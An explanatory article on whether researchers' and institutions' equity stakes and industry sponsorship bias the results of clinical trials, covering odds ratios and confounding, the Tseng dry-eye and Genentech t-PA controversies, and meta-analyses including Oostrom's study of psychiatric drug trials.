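# Evidence that equity ownership biases researchers' and institutions' conclusions

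## What equity and sponsorship are, and how bias is measured

Equity is ownership in a company: shares, stock options (the right to buy shares later at a price fixed now) or any other stake whose value rises and falls with the company's. Scientists who test a company's products sometimes hold equity in it, as do some of the universities, hospitals and foundations that employ or fund them. These holdings may bias the research, meaning that they push its findings systematically in the company's favour. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where randomised trials (experiments in which chance decides who gets a treatment) follow a common format and their published reports now usually state the authors' financial interests. Researchers can therefore collect hundreds of trials and count how often those with shareholders among their authors had results that favoured the product. The results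 of this count are harder to interpret, because a company in which an author holds shares has usually paid for the trial too.

Owning shares is one kind of conflict of interest a researcher can have. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the current guideline on what a trial report should contain, defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence someone's professional judgement or actions on a primary one, such as finding out whether a drug works. The term implies no wrongdoing. Even a scrupulous shareholder has a conflict of interest, and a pattern of favourable findings across many shareholders' trials does not show that any one of them cheated.

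### Kinds of financial interest

A company sponsors a study when it pays for the study and has an interest in the result. For example, a drug maker is a sponsor when it pays a hospital to test its new blood-pressure pill. Hopewell and colleagues also count free drugs, equipment, and the services of statisticians or medical writers as sponsorship.

A personal financial tie is a private benefit that a researcher gets from a company, as distinct from money for the study. If a cardiologist testing a pill gets $10,000 from its maker for advice, the cardiologist has a personal tie, whoever funds the trial. Salary, royalties and equity, such as 1,000 of the company's shares, are personal ties too. A researcher can easily have both a personal tie to a company and research funding from it. *Conflicts of interest in translational research* describes a researcher who receives equity for sitting on a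 company's scientific advisory board, after which the company sponsors research in her laboratory.

An institutional stake is equity that belongs to an organisation, and it can exist even if no individual on the trial owns any. For example, a university might license a professor's invention to a start-up, take shares in return, and then let its own hospital run the trial. The National Academy of Medicine's definition of an institutional conflict, quoted in *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, also includes the finances of an institution's senior officials. *Should an Institution That Has Commercial Rights in a New Drug* (McKinney and Korn, 2005) describes the death of Jesse Gelsinger in a gene-therapy trial in Philadelphia. The attorney Alan Milstein argued that an investment worth millions of dollars had blinded both the investigator and the institution to warning signs about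 the treatment. This was a lawyer's argument and does not establish why the warning signs were missed.

A person or institution has an indirect stake in a company when they depend on its share price through someone else's holdings. For example, a charity has an indirect stake if its main donor keeps most of a fortune in one company's stock. If the share price collapses, next year's grants may shrink, even though the charity and its staff own no shares. Disclosure rules tend not to cover such stakes. The US rule for federal health-research contracts, in eCFR's *Responsible Prospective Contractors* (2011), covers the holdings of investigators, their spouses and their dependent children. It excludes income from mutual funds and retirement accounts whose investments the investigator does not control, and it does not cover a donor's portfolio.

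### Why equity pays differently from a fee

Two researchers might test a product for a start-up worth $20 million, one for a flat fee of $10,000 and the other while owning 1% of the company, a stake worth $200,000. If a good result doubles the company's value, the shareholder gains $200,000. If a bad result wipes out three quarters of the value, the shareholder loses $150,000. The other researcher's fee is $10,000 in both cases.

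Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome*, draw the same contrast between shareholders, whose shares may rise in price as a direct result of a positive trial, and people paid a fee to conduct a study, who do not necessarily earn more if it succeeds. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this contrast in its disclosure rule, *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (eCFR, 1998), which classes equity with royalties and explicit bonuses for good results as pay that could be higher for a favourable outcome. When the FDA judges how far an interest threatens a study's reliability, it may consider how much the interest would gain in value if the product were approved.

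The contrast is less clear in practice. A consultant who hopes for another $10,000 next year has some reason to please the company, even though this year's fee is safe. A shareholding can also be a weak incentive. If one good trial raises the share price of a $200 billion drug company by 1%, someone with $50,000 of its stock gains $500. The FDA's thresholds partly reflect this variation in incentives, since they count a stake of any size in an unlisted company but only stakes above $50,000 in a listed one. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado recorded stock ownership as yes or no, so their data would not distinguish a founder's stake from a small holding in a giant firm.

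### Where an interest can act

Any financial interest, including equity, can affect a study at several points. It can affect the choice of question, as when a company pays to compare its pill with a placebo but never with the cheap generic drug that doctors would otherwise prescribe. It can also affect the design. For example, a trial against the generic may use too low a dose of the generic or enroll only the patients most likely to respond to the new pill. During the trial, it can affect judgments such as whether a patient's ambiguous symptom was a side effect.

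Investigators also make choices during analysis. They can turn a graded scale into a yes-or-no outcome and put the cut-off where the new pill looks best. Publication bias, the tendency for studies with welcome results to be published more often than others, can then mislead readers even if every trial was honest. If ten trials test a useless drug and only the two with lucky results reach a journal, the drug appears to work. Finally, researchers must put into words what their numbers mean.

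Sponsors are often involved in most stages of a trial. Hopewell and colleagues cite a survey in which authors reported on 200 trials fully funded by industry. The funder took part in the design of 173, the data analysis of 146 and the reporting of 173. An author who merely owns shares has only as much influence as their role in the trial allows. A principal investigator has a good deal of influence over the analysis plan, but someone who recruits patients at one of forty hospitals has little.

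Safeguards also protect some stages of a study and not others. The FDA takes account of blinding (keeping people unaware of who got which treatment), objective measurements, and the use of many investigators, most of them without a financial interest. These protect the conduct of a trial, but they don't stop a company from choosing a weak comparator or an author from writing an overly favorable conclusion.

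### Favourable results and favourable conclusions

A favourable result is a finding that helps the company. For most trial studies, this means a statistically significant difference in favour of its product on the primary outcome, the measure the investigators named in advance as the main one. By convention, a difference is statistically significant when one at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time if the treatments were equal. A favourable conclusion is the authors' written judgement in the product's favour, which usually but not always agrees with the result.

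Rattinger and Bero (2009), in *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones*, coded results and conclusions separately for 61 trials of glitazones, a class of diabetes drug. They called a result favourable if the glitazone did significantly better, and a conclusion favourable if the trial's authors preferred the glitazone to the alternative. In the few trials that set out to show only that the glitazone was no worse, finding no difference counted as a favourable result. In nine trials the authors favoured the glitazone although it had controlled blood sugar no better than the alternative, or worse. Two of the nine were mainly about blood fats or inflammation, so the mismatch in those two may not reflect bias. In four other trials the glitazone controlled blood sugar better, but the authors concluded that the treatments were equivalent.

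The gap was wider in a study of meta-analyses, which are papers that pool data from several earlier studies. In *Financial ties and concordance between results and conclusions in meta-analyses*, Yank, Rennie and Bero (2007) examined 124 meta-analyses of blood-pressure drugs, 49 of which had financial ties to a single drug company. Of those 49, 27 had favourable results and 45 had favourable conclusions, so at least 18 drew a favourable conclusion without a favourable result. This is good evidence that researchers' interpretations can differ from what their data show. We can learn little from it about equity, because the study counted funding, authors' affiliations and publication in a company-sponsored journal supplement all as financial ties.

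Researchers call this kind of writing spin. The standard definition, used in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, covers reporting strategies, "from whatever motive", that present a treatment as beneficial when the primary outcome showed no significant difference, or that distract readers from that result. Spin is common enough that share ownership isn't needed to explain it. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found it in 25 of 71 trials, most often as optimistic phrases such as "trend toward improvement".

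A favourable result is weaker evidence of bias than an unsupported conclusion, because the drug may work. Detecting bias in results requires comparing groups of studies.

### The odds ratio

Suppose that 100 trials have a shareholder among their authors and 75 of them are favourable, while another 100 have none and 50 are favourable. The odds of an outcome are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. For the shareholders' trials the odds are 75 to 25, or 3. For the others they are 50 to 50, or 1. The odds ratio is one divided by the other:

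(75 ÷ 25) ÷ (50 ÷ 50) = 3

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Here the odds ratio is 3, but the outcome is 1.5 times as likely (75% ÷ 50%), not three times. This ratio of the proportions is called the risk ratio.

The odds ratio and the ratio of proportions are nearly equal when the outcome is rare (2% against 1% gives 2.02 and 2), but they differ more as it becomes common. Favourable trial results are very common. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, the results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (about 92%) and in 85 of 106 funded by industry together with others (about 80%). The odds ratio is 2.9, while the ratio of proportions is about 1.15. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, roughly the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 1.5 to 5.4, so the estimate of 2.9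 is fairly imprecise.

Researchers tolerate the odds ratio mainly because logistic regression, the usual way to account for several factors at once, produces it directly.

### Confounding and adjustment

Confounding is a false or distorted association that a third factor produces through its links to both of the things under comparison. Sponsorship is the obvious suspect here. Studies that companies sponsor have favourable results more often, as Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* found, and they are also where the shareholders are. These invented figures show what can follow:

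| Trials | Favourable | Unfavourable | Percentage favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-funded, with a shareholder | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| Company-funded, no shareholder | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| Publicly funded, no shareholder | 40 | 60 | 40% |

Someone who ignores funding will see favourable results in 35 of the 50 trials that had a shareholder and 75 of the 150 that didn't, which gives an odds ratio of 2.33. Among company-funded trials, the odds ratio is exactly 1. Ownership has no effect in this example, and the whole association comes from who funded the trials.

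Statistical adjustment is a way of making the second comparison for many factors together. A simple logistic regression has the form

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × S + c × F

where p is the probability of a favourable result, S is 1 if an author holds shares and 0 otherwise, and F is 1 if a company paid. The computer finds the values of a, b and c that best fit the trials, and e raised to the power b is the adjusted odds ratio for shares, with funding held constant. For the table above it is 1.

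Adjustment can separate the effect of equity from the effects of funding and employment only if the data include cases where they occur separately. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado found at least one shareholder author in 74 of 148 trials with for-profit funding, 7 of 117 with mixed funding and none of 244 with non-profit funding, so their data cannot show how shareholders behave in trials without company money. Lundh and Bero (2017), in *The ties that bind*, suggest that this overlap between funding and personal ties is one reason studies of trial authors' ties have disagreed. Equity also overlaps with employment. One of the model disclosure statements that Hopewell and colleagues reprint, from a Merck-funded trial, lists three authors who were full-time employees and also owned Merck stock. If the shareholders and employees in a dataset were all the same people, a regression could not separate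 the effects of equity and employment.

Too much adjustment can also mislead. If shareholders bias trials by picking weak comparators, an analysis that holds the comparator constant will remove the effect it is meant to measure.

Some financial ties also go undeclared. Hopewell and colleagues cite a study in which 102 of 203 authors on industry-funded trials had undisclosed conflicts of interest, compared with 35 of 115 authors on other trials. These were conflicts of all kinds, not only shares. If some people counted as non-shareholders actually hold shares, the shareholder and non-shareholder groups will usually look more alike than they are.

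### Reverse causation and the ideal comparison

People buy shares in what they already expect to succeed. An investigator may invest after seeing promising early data, and an inventor may found a company around only the most promising of ten compounds. Their trials would then have favourable results more often than other people's, even if ownership never affected their judgement. This is reverse causation, in which the prospect of a good result leads people to own shares. Adjusting for funding does not remove this problem.

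Disclosure rules can also cause a trial's success to determine who is recorded as a shareholder. The FDA's $50,000 threshold applies during a study and for one year afterwards. An investigator with $30,000 of listed stock would have nothing to report under it until good news doubled the price, and a record that used this rule would then list the investigator as a shareholder because the trial succeeded. Earlier declarations reduce this problem. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), the companion guideline for trial plans, calls for the protocol to include the conflicts of interest of principal investigators and steering-committee members. Because the protocol is written before there are any results, these declarations show that a holding came before the results, but not why the person held it.

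Isolating the effect of ownership would require comparing trials of the same product, with the same funder and design, some with a shareholder among the authors and some without. Comparing trials of one product rules out the possibility that shareholders simply invested in the better drug. Keeping the funder the same removes differences in sponsorship, and keeping the design the same rules out a weaker comparator or the selection of patients more likely to respond well. Given enough trials to outweigh luck, any remaining difference would have to come from how the researchers ran, analysed, published and wrote up the trials. Unless the shares had been assigned at random, however, the shareholders might also differ from their colleagues in some other way, such as being more enthusiastic about the drug.

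## Two drug trials of the 1980s whose investigators held stock

In late 1988, two controversies, one over an ointment for dry eyes and the other over a drug for heart attacks, made researchers' stockholdings a public issue in American medicine. The ointment's maker sponsored the disputed eye study, but the US government funded the heart trials, so the heart case is closer to an example of equity ownership without company sponsorship.

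### Scheffer Tseng's vitamin A ointment

Scheffer Tseng, an ophthalmologist, thought vitamin A could repair the surface of severely dry eyes. *Topical retinoid treatment for various dry-eye disorders* (1985) describes 22 patients who used an ointment of retinoic acid, a form of the vitamin. All still had symptoms despite the strongest conventional treatment they could tolerate. Six had keratoconjunctivitis sicca, the common form of chronic dry eye, and the other sixteen had eye damage from scarring diseases, drugs, surgery or radiation. After treatment, every patient improved on at least one measure: symptoms, eyesight, tear production or a dye test for surface damage. Cell samples also showed diseased tissue returning to normal.

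The paper's abstract mentions no placebo group. People who enter a study when their symptoms are at their worst often improve without treatment, and with four measures, some will improve on at least one by chance. A study like this could therefore have misled even an ophthalmologist who owned no shares.

Tseng later tested the ointment as a research fellow at the Massachusetts Eye and Ear Infirmary, a Harvard-affiliated hospital, under Kenneth Kenyon, an associate professor. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Eye Researcher Takes Leave* (1988), the two men allegedly helped to organise a company, Spectra Pharmaceutical Services, to make and sell the ointment while Tseng was giving it to nearly 300 patients. A. Edward Maumenee, who had taught them both at Johns Hopkins University, became its chairman and chief stockholder. A Crimson editorial, *Interesting Conflicts* (1988), put Tseng's stake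 at $3.4 million and Kenyon's at $340,000. The editorial drew on an investigation by The Boston Globe (1988), which broke the story that October.

The Globe reported that Tseng and his family made more than $1 million from Spectra stock. Kenyon gave up his profits after a Harvard Medical School inquiry found a conflict of interest. Neither Crimson article dates the sales. The dates matter because investigators suspected Tseng of manipulating the stock, and selling just before disappointing results came out would be more suspicious than selling a year earlier. Even suspicious timing, though, would not be evidence of how he had judged his patients' eyes.

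The official inquiries reached different verdicts. The medical school's dean, Daniel Tosteson, said Tseng's research had lacked "sufficient safeguards to protect against potential bias". Harvard's president, Derek Bok, said the university had not known of Tseng's financial interest because nobody had followed its reporting rules. *Hospital faulted for dry eye study* (1989) records that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, also criticised how the hospital had run the study.

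In May 1990 the state medical board brought charges against both doctors. Murray, in *State Clears Prof Of Ethics Charges*, summarises the ruling of the magistrate, Joan Fink, which is the closest thing to a statement of the doctors' defence. Tseng was charged with changing the study's protocol and giving a patient an experimental drug without consulting the proper committees. Fink found that he had broken hospital policy, but she accepted that he gave the drug in a sincere attempt to help someone desperately ill, and she found that the study never put patients' safety at risk. She also rejected the charge that he had publicly exaggerated his Harvard results, because the remarks were about his earlier work at Johns Hopkins. She found no evidence that Kenyon had acted unethically or fraudulently. The board later dismissed all the charges but expressed "concerns" about both men's conduct.

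Fink found that Harvard's policy at the time did not forbid the doctors to own Spectra stock during the study. This is compatible with what Tosteson and Bok said, because a researcher can have a large conflict of interest, and fail to report it, even when the rules allow the conflict. Harvard has since tightened its rules. From March 1990 its doctors needed a committee's approval to hold stock in a company while doing clinical research for it. Harvard Magazine's *Controlling Conflicts of Interest* describes a general ban on clinical research by faculty with a financial interest in the product's owner, with exceptions for small holdings.

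Meanwhile, other researchers had compared the ointment with a placebo. *Topical retinoid therapy for squamous metaplasia of various ocular surface disorders* (Soong, Martin and colleagues, 1988) analysed the 116 of its 161 patients who had enough follow-up. In common dry eye the ointment did no better than the placebo. In the scarring diseases it partly reversed an abnormal hardening of the eye's surface, at one site, but symptoms improved no more than on placebo. *Open-label Crossover Study of Vitamin A Ointment as a Treatment for Keratoconjunctivitis* (Gilbard, Huang and colleagues, 1989) gave 11 patients with common dry eye both ointments and again found no benefit from vitamin A. Seven patients preferred the placebo and two the vitamin.

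Tseng was therefore wrong about relief from dry eye and perhaps partly right about the tissue. Bias from his shares could explain the error, but so could the lack of a placebo group. The order of events also weakens the case that his shares biased him. Reason's *Ties That Bind* (2007), a magazine article sceptical of the alarm over conflicts of interest, says Tseng rushed to found Spectra after he published his findings in 1985. If so, the promising result led to the shares, and the shares could have influenced the 1985 paper only if he was already planning a company. Bias from the shares is more plausible in the Harvard study, since he owned stock while it was under way. But Spectra also sponsored that study, and the evidence from this case cannot separate the effect of his stock from that of the sponsorship.

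### Genentech's clot-dissolving drug

Most heart attacks begin when a clot blocks an artery that feeds the heart muscle. In the mid-1980s cardiologists were comparing two drugs that dissolve such clots. Streptokinase, the older drug, came from bacteria. Tissue plasminogen activator, or t-PA, was a genetically engineered version of a human protein. The California company Genentech sold t-PA as Activase for about ten times the price of streptokinase.

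The NIH funded a series of t-PA trials called TIMI (Thrombolysis in Myocardial Infarction). The first compared the two drugs by taking X-ray images of patients' coronary arteries and counting how many blocked ones had reopened after 90 minutes. On this measure t-PA did about twice as well. An opened artery is a surrogate outcome, meaning a quick measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about, in this case survival. Reopening an artery doesn't guarantee survival, because the artery may open too late to save the heart muscle or close again the next day, and a drug that dissolves clots can also cause fatal bleeding in the brain.

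Advisers to the FDA made this distinction on 29 May 1987. They agreed that t-PA dissolved clots but said Genentech had not shown that it prolonged lives, according to The Scientist's *Genentech's TPA Faced Tougher Test Before FDA*. They declined to recommend t-PA but recommended streptokinase for intravenous use the same day. Genentech's shares fell by $11.50, or nearly a quarter, to $36.75, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987).

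The House Committee on Government Operations' *Federal response to misconduct in science* (1989) records a hearing on 29 September 1988 at which a subcommittee led by Ted Weiss, a New York Democrat, examined the t-PA trials. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported the subcommittee's central allegation, that two members of the NIH executive committee overseeing the trials had stock and stock options in Genentech. The newsletter did not name the two members, give the size of their holdings or include a reply from them.

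Victor Marder, a haematologist at the University of Rochester, defended the trials at the hearing. He had served on the board that monitored the first TIMI trials, and he testified that "even if someone were biased the data could not be changed". He also thought the FDA had been right to approve t-PA in November 1987, but he found it suspicious that the agency approved t-PA and streptokinase within a week of each other when its advisers had backed only streptokinase. He believed people with no connection to a study should advise on such decisions.

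Marder's defence covers the data but not the trial's design, and an executive committee can favour a drug by choosing a measure on which the drug is likely to do well. But there was also a good practical reason to measure opened arteries rather than deaths. A few hundred patients are enough to show that one drug opens twice as many arteries as another, whereas detecting a difference of one percentage point in the death rate takes tens of thousands.

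Three trials of that size followed. The patient totals for ISIS-3 and GUSTO include people who received other treatments, and the GUSTO figure for streptokinase combines two groups.

| Trial | Patients | Period | Deaths on t-PA | Deaths on streptokinase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GISSI-2 (1990) | 12,490 | in hospital | 9.0% | 8.6% |
| ISIS-3 (1992) | 41,299 | 35 days | 10.3% | 10.6% |
| GUSTO (1993) | 41,021 | 30 days | 6.3% | 7.3% |

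The differences in GISSI-2 and ISIS-3 are small enough to be chance. The Scientist's *Takeover Is Rx For tPA Blues At Genentech* reported that GISSI-2, an Italian study, showed t-PA to be no more effective than a drug that cost a tenth as much. In ISIS-3, t-PA also caused more bleeding in the brain, and a critic of the drug told the trade publication BioWorld that its defenders could not keep disputing the data.

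Genentech's scientific objection to ISIS-3 was that its patients received heparin, a drug that stops new clots from forming, by injection under the skin, whereas American doctors gave it into a vein. According to BioWorld, the company argued that GUSTO would be a fairer test because it used intravenous heparin. The argument was self-interested but not unreasonable, since ISIS-3 had also used another manufacturer's version of t-PA.

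GUSTO found one fewer death per hundred patients with t-PA than with streptokinase. But BioWorld noted that its organisers gave t-PA over 90 minutes, while the approved method took three hours. GUSTO therefore supports the faster method and does not show that the earlier trials were wrong about the slower one. Genentech's shares rose by $4.75 to $37.50 on the day of the news, according to BioWorld. About a year later they slipped when a leading medical journal judged t-PA only slightly better than streptokinase and advised limited use. The Los Angeles Times' *Genentech Stock Falls After Journal Questions Drug's Value* put the price of streptokinase at about a tenth of t-PA's. If t-PA cost $2,200 a dose, as an analyst quoted by BioWorld assumed, the difference was about $2,000 a patient. Using t-PA then cost about $200,000 more for each additional survivor ($2,000 ÷ 0.01), so people who agreed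 about the deaths could still disagree about which drug to use.

In 1988 the two committee members might have believed that t-PA opened more arteries than streptokinase, which was true. They might have believed that the three-hour treatment would save more lives, which GISSI-2 and ISIS-3 did not support, or that t-PA would prove better once doctors learned how to give it, which GUSTO did support. Their reputations would have fallen in 1990 and recovered in 1993 without any change in what they owned or how honestly they had reasoned.

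GUSTO, the large trial most favourable to t-PA, also complicates any simple link between money and favourable results, because it restricted personal payments to investigators. Its steering committee ruled out consulting fees, travel money and other payments from the trial's five corporate sponsors until a year after publication. Genentech was one of those sponsors, however, so the rule did not remove the influence of sponsorship.

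The affair affected regulation more than the science. In 1990 the parent committee of Weiss's subcommittee issued a report, *Are Scientific Misconduct and Conflicts of Interest Hazardous to Our Health?* ACCC's *House Committee Urges Controls on Biomedical Research*, a notice from an association of cancer centres, says the report accused universities and the NIH of failing to investigate conflicts adequately. The government had just dropped a proposal to strictly limit what federally funded researchers could own. In 1995 the NIH instead required them to disclose their financial interests to their universities. The Wilson Quarterly's *Tainted Science?* traces this rule to the controversy over Genentech's drug.

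### Inferring bias from a scandal

The Tseng case does not prove that owning shares corrupts judgement. Tseng had a fortune at stake and his ointment failed, but many early treatments fail, including those of researchers who own no stock. Suppose that shareholders run 100 of 1,000 drug studies, and that 30% of studies wrongly favour the drug, whoever runs them. A reporter who investigates the shareholders will find 30 studies in which a researcher with stock wrongly favoured a drug. Each will look damning, although ownership made no difference. To discover that, the reporter would also need to count the 270 mistaken studies among the 900 run by people without shares, which exposés rarely cover.

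A correct conclusion doesn't show whether the investigator was biased either. An investigator who exaggerates a drug's benefit to lift the share price is biased even if the drug later turns out to work. A single case could be better evidence if it included a record of the judgement itself, such as a conflicting assessment of the same patients by a colleague without shares, or an analysis plan that changed after the investigator bought stock. Fink's finding about Tseng's protocol comes closest, but Murray does not say whether Tseng's changes made the ointment look better.

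Reason instead argues that the scandals are reassuring, because researchers run thousands of trials a year and yet critics keep citing the same handful of cases from two decades. Two of the four cases it lists concern a drug company's threat to sue a researcher who wanted to publish unwelcome findings, not researchers' shares. More importantly, a short list of scandals is reassuring only if outsiders can usually find out what financial interests researchers have. The Wilson Quarterly describes a survey in which only one of 268 scientific papers whose authors had interests such as a related patent or a major shareholding disclosed them.

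## How much sponsorship alone changes reported results

Researchers who study sponsorship take hundreds of trials, not just the ones that became scandals, and compare company-funded trials with the rest. Because companies pay for most of the trials whose authors hold their stock, the sponsorship effect is the baseline for judging any estimate of bias from stock ownership.

### The overall association

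*Scope and impact of financial conflicts of interest in biomedical research* (Bekelman, Li and Gross, 2003) pooled eight articles covering 1,140 studies. Industry-sponsored studies reached pro-industry conclusions more often (odds ratio 3.60, 95% confidence interval 2.63 to 4.91). Some of those studies may also have involved an institutional stake, since roughly two thirds of academic institutions held equity in start-ups that sponsored research there.

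The current Cochrane review, which Lundh and colleagues published in 2017, draws on 75 papers about drugs and medical devices. Studies with industry sponsors had favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies (interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). Most of the gap between these numbers and 3.60 arises because they are risk ratios and 3.60 is an odds ratio. If two thirds of independent studies reach a favourable conclusion, their odds of doing so are 2 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 3.6 gives 7.2 to 1, or a probability of 88%, which is 1.32 times two thirds.

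Lundh and colleagues also found that results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies (risk ratio 0.83). *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (2003) covers 370 trials. Researchers recommended the experimental drug as the treatment of choice in 51% of the trials with for-profit funding and 16% of those with non-profit funding. After adjustment for the size of the treatment effect and side effects, among other factors, the odds ratio was still 5.3. The wide confidence interval (2.0 to 14.4) makes the size of this association very uncertain, but better results do not seem to explain the more favorable conclusions.

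Poor technique doesn't seem to explain the pattern either. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well they randomised patients, followed them up or reported planned outcomes, and found that sponsored studies were better at blinding.

### Better drugs and weaker comparators

Companies tend to spend their trial budgets on the compounds that look most promising, which can produce favourable results without any bias. A public agency may instead fund a trial because doctors doubt that a treatment works.

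Companies also choose the treatment their drug is compared with. Lundh told ScienceNordic that some pick a drug that is no longer the standard treatment, or use too low a dose of the rival. Every number in such a trial can be accurate, and readers cannot tell from a pooled odds ratio whether favourable results came from this kind of design or from researchers misjudging the data.

*The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* found that the main result was positive in 85% of industry-funded trials and 67% of the others. The choice of comparator may explain part of this gap, which was smaller among trials against an active treatment (85% and 71%) and among trials against placebo or no treatment (89% and 80%). Neither of these smaller gaps was statistically significant, but only 37 of the 157 trials lacked industry funding, so a real difference could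 easily have gone undetected.

### The same drugs with different sponsors

A cleaner test compares trials of the same two drugs that had different sponsors. The economist Tamar Oostrom (2024) did this for psychiatric drugs in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor came out ahead of Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. All of the trials were double-blind. Three trials are very few, though, and if funding made no difference and the 13 wins fell at random among the 17 trials, those three would contain at most one win about one time in eight.

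Oostrom therefore repeated the comparison across as many drugs as possible, using trials from two large reviews, one of antipsychotics and one of antidepressants (Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues, 2018, *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs*). The main analysis used 509 published trials with 1,215 arms, or groups of patients who all get the same treatment. Oostrom measured efficacy for antidepressants as the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half, usually after about eight weeks, and for antipsychotics as the average improvement on a symptom scale.

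Five antidepressants had some placebo-controlled trials sponsored by the drug's maker and others that were not. In the raw figures, the share of patients who responded was 17 percentage points higher on the drug than on placebo in the sponsored trials, and 8 points higher in the rest. In trials comparing two antidepressants, a drug's response rate was on average 5 points higher than its competitor's when its maker sponsored the trial, and 2 points lower for the same drug when its maker did not. Some of these comparisons have very unequal numbers of sponsored and unsponsored arms. For paroxetine against placebo, there were 29 sponsored arms and one unsponsored arm.

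To combine all the comparisons, Oostrom fitted a regression that in simplified form is

E = a + b × S + c × X + G

E is the drug's efficacy minus that of the placebo, or that of the least effective treatment if there was no placebo. S is 1 if the drug had a sponsor in that trial and 0 if not, and X stands for the publication period and the symptom scale. G is a separate constant for each drug in each pairing, so Effexor has one constant when tested against Prozac and another when tested against placebo. Because of G, the estimate of b depends only on differences between trials that made the same comparison.

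Oostrom estimated b at 0.17 standard deviations. The average drug's advantage was 0.35, so sponsorship made a drug look about 49% more effective. These are standard deviations across trial arms, not across patients, so they can't be compared with the effect sizes medical journals usually print. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.27, or a gain of 20% to 78%. Sponsored drugs were also 10 percentage points more likely to be significantly better than the comparator, against an average of 24%, and 28 points more likely to be the best treatment in their trial, against an average of 39%.

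The estimate varies with the trials included and the weight each gets:

| Trials compared | Sponsorship effect | Average advantage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All published trials | 0.17 | 0.35 | 49% |
| Drug pairs with at least one unsponsored trial | 0.16 | 0.41 | 39% |
| Drug pairs with only industry-funded trials | 0.25 | 0.30 | 83% |
| All, weighted by number of patients | 0.10 | 0.30 | 33% |
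| Only trials after the drug's approval | 0.15 | 0.43 | 34% |
| Antidepressants only | 0.22 | 0.36 | 60% |
| Antipsychotics only (could be chance) | 0.09 | 0.31 | 30% |

The 83% figure is so high because it comes from comparing rival companies' trials. Wyeth wanted Effexor to win and Eli Lilly wanted Prozac to win, so the difference between their trials reflects two opposing biases. The 39% figure is probably more useful for a question about shareholders, because it comes closer to comparing an interested party with a disinterested one.

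Oostrom also confirmed that simpler comparisons overstate the effect of sponsorship. The estimated effect was 0.38, more than twice the main estimate, when the analysis ignored which drug a trial tested. Part of the excess arises because placebo arms never have a sponsor and usually do worst. Companies also tested more effective drugs than other funders did, and they tested any given drug against weaker competitors.

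### Trial design, missing trials and registration

Sponsors might get better results for the same drug by running their trials differently. Oostrom checked dose, trial length and size, along with the patients' age, sex, initial severity and dropout rate. Adjusting for all of them lowered the estimated sponsorship effect only from 0.17 to 0.16. Oostrom then predicted each drug's efficacy from these features alone, to see whether sponsors had picked conditions that suited their products. The predictions accounted for only 4% of the sponsorship effect, but the interval around that figure runs from −38% to 45%, so design could still explain a substantial share. The data also did not cover every difference, such as whether sponsors recruited patients who were more likely to take their pills.

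Publication bias looks more important. Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials. A sponsored arm whose relative efficacy was one standard deviation higher was 15 percentage points more likely to be in a published trial. For unsponsored arms the difference was 3 points, which could be chance. In the unpublished trials, sponsored drugs instead did worse than the same drugs without a sponsor.

Adding the 77 trials to the analysis cut the sponsorship effect by about 20%. Oostrom's data included results for only 23% of the 163 relevant antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, which suggests that about four trials took place for each one in the data. Counting every unpublished trial four times cut the effect by about half. Adding enough unpublished trials to make the whole sample four times as large cut it by about 90%.

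The 90% figure comes from what Oostrom calls a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation and needs a lot of caution. Oostrom counted each unpublished trial 19 times, so 77 trials stood in for almost 1,500. The calculation understates publication bias if companies release their less embarrassing failures, because the missing trials are then worse than the known ones. It may overstate the bias if many of the missing trials ran out of patients or money.

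FDA records give more direct evidence that antidepressant trials with unfavorable results go unpublished. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* (Ioannidis, 2008) describes a review of 74 trials that companies had registered with the agency. The FDA judged 38 of them positive, and all but one of those were published. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports 23 unpublished trials, so about 22 of the 36 trials without a positive result were never published. Each drug also looked 10% to 41% less effective in the FDA's data than in the journals, partly because some articles reported their analyses selectively.

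A company can leave a whole trial unpublished, but an author who merely owns its shares usually cannot. If most of the sponsorship effect comes from unpublished trials, there is less reason to expect an equally large effect from shareholders who only analyse data or write up results. A founder who controls a small company is different, because they may decide both what to test and what to publish.

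Registration makes missing trials easier to spot, since a public entry exists even if the results never appear. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to require registration for publication, and trials starting from that July had to register before enrolling patients. Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of 0.22 in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. The effect was approximately zero among pre-registered trials, but these included only 12% of arms, and the difference from unregistered trials was significant only at the 10% level. Among other changes, a 2007 US law required companies to report results, and Oostrom could not separate its influence from that of registration. Whatever caused the decline, an estimate from trials of the 1980s and 1990s may be a poor guide to the effect of sponsorship today.

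### Personal ties within the sponsorship estimate

Oostrom counts a trial arm as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer funded the trial, if an author was affiliated with the company, if the data came from the company's website, or if the authors named the company in their acknowledgements or conflict-of-interest statement. An arm of a publicly funded trial would therefore count as sponsored if an author declared shares in the drug's maker.

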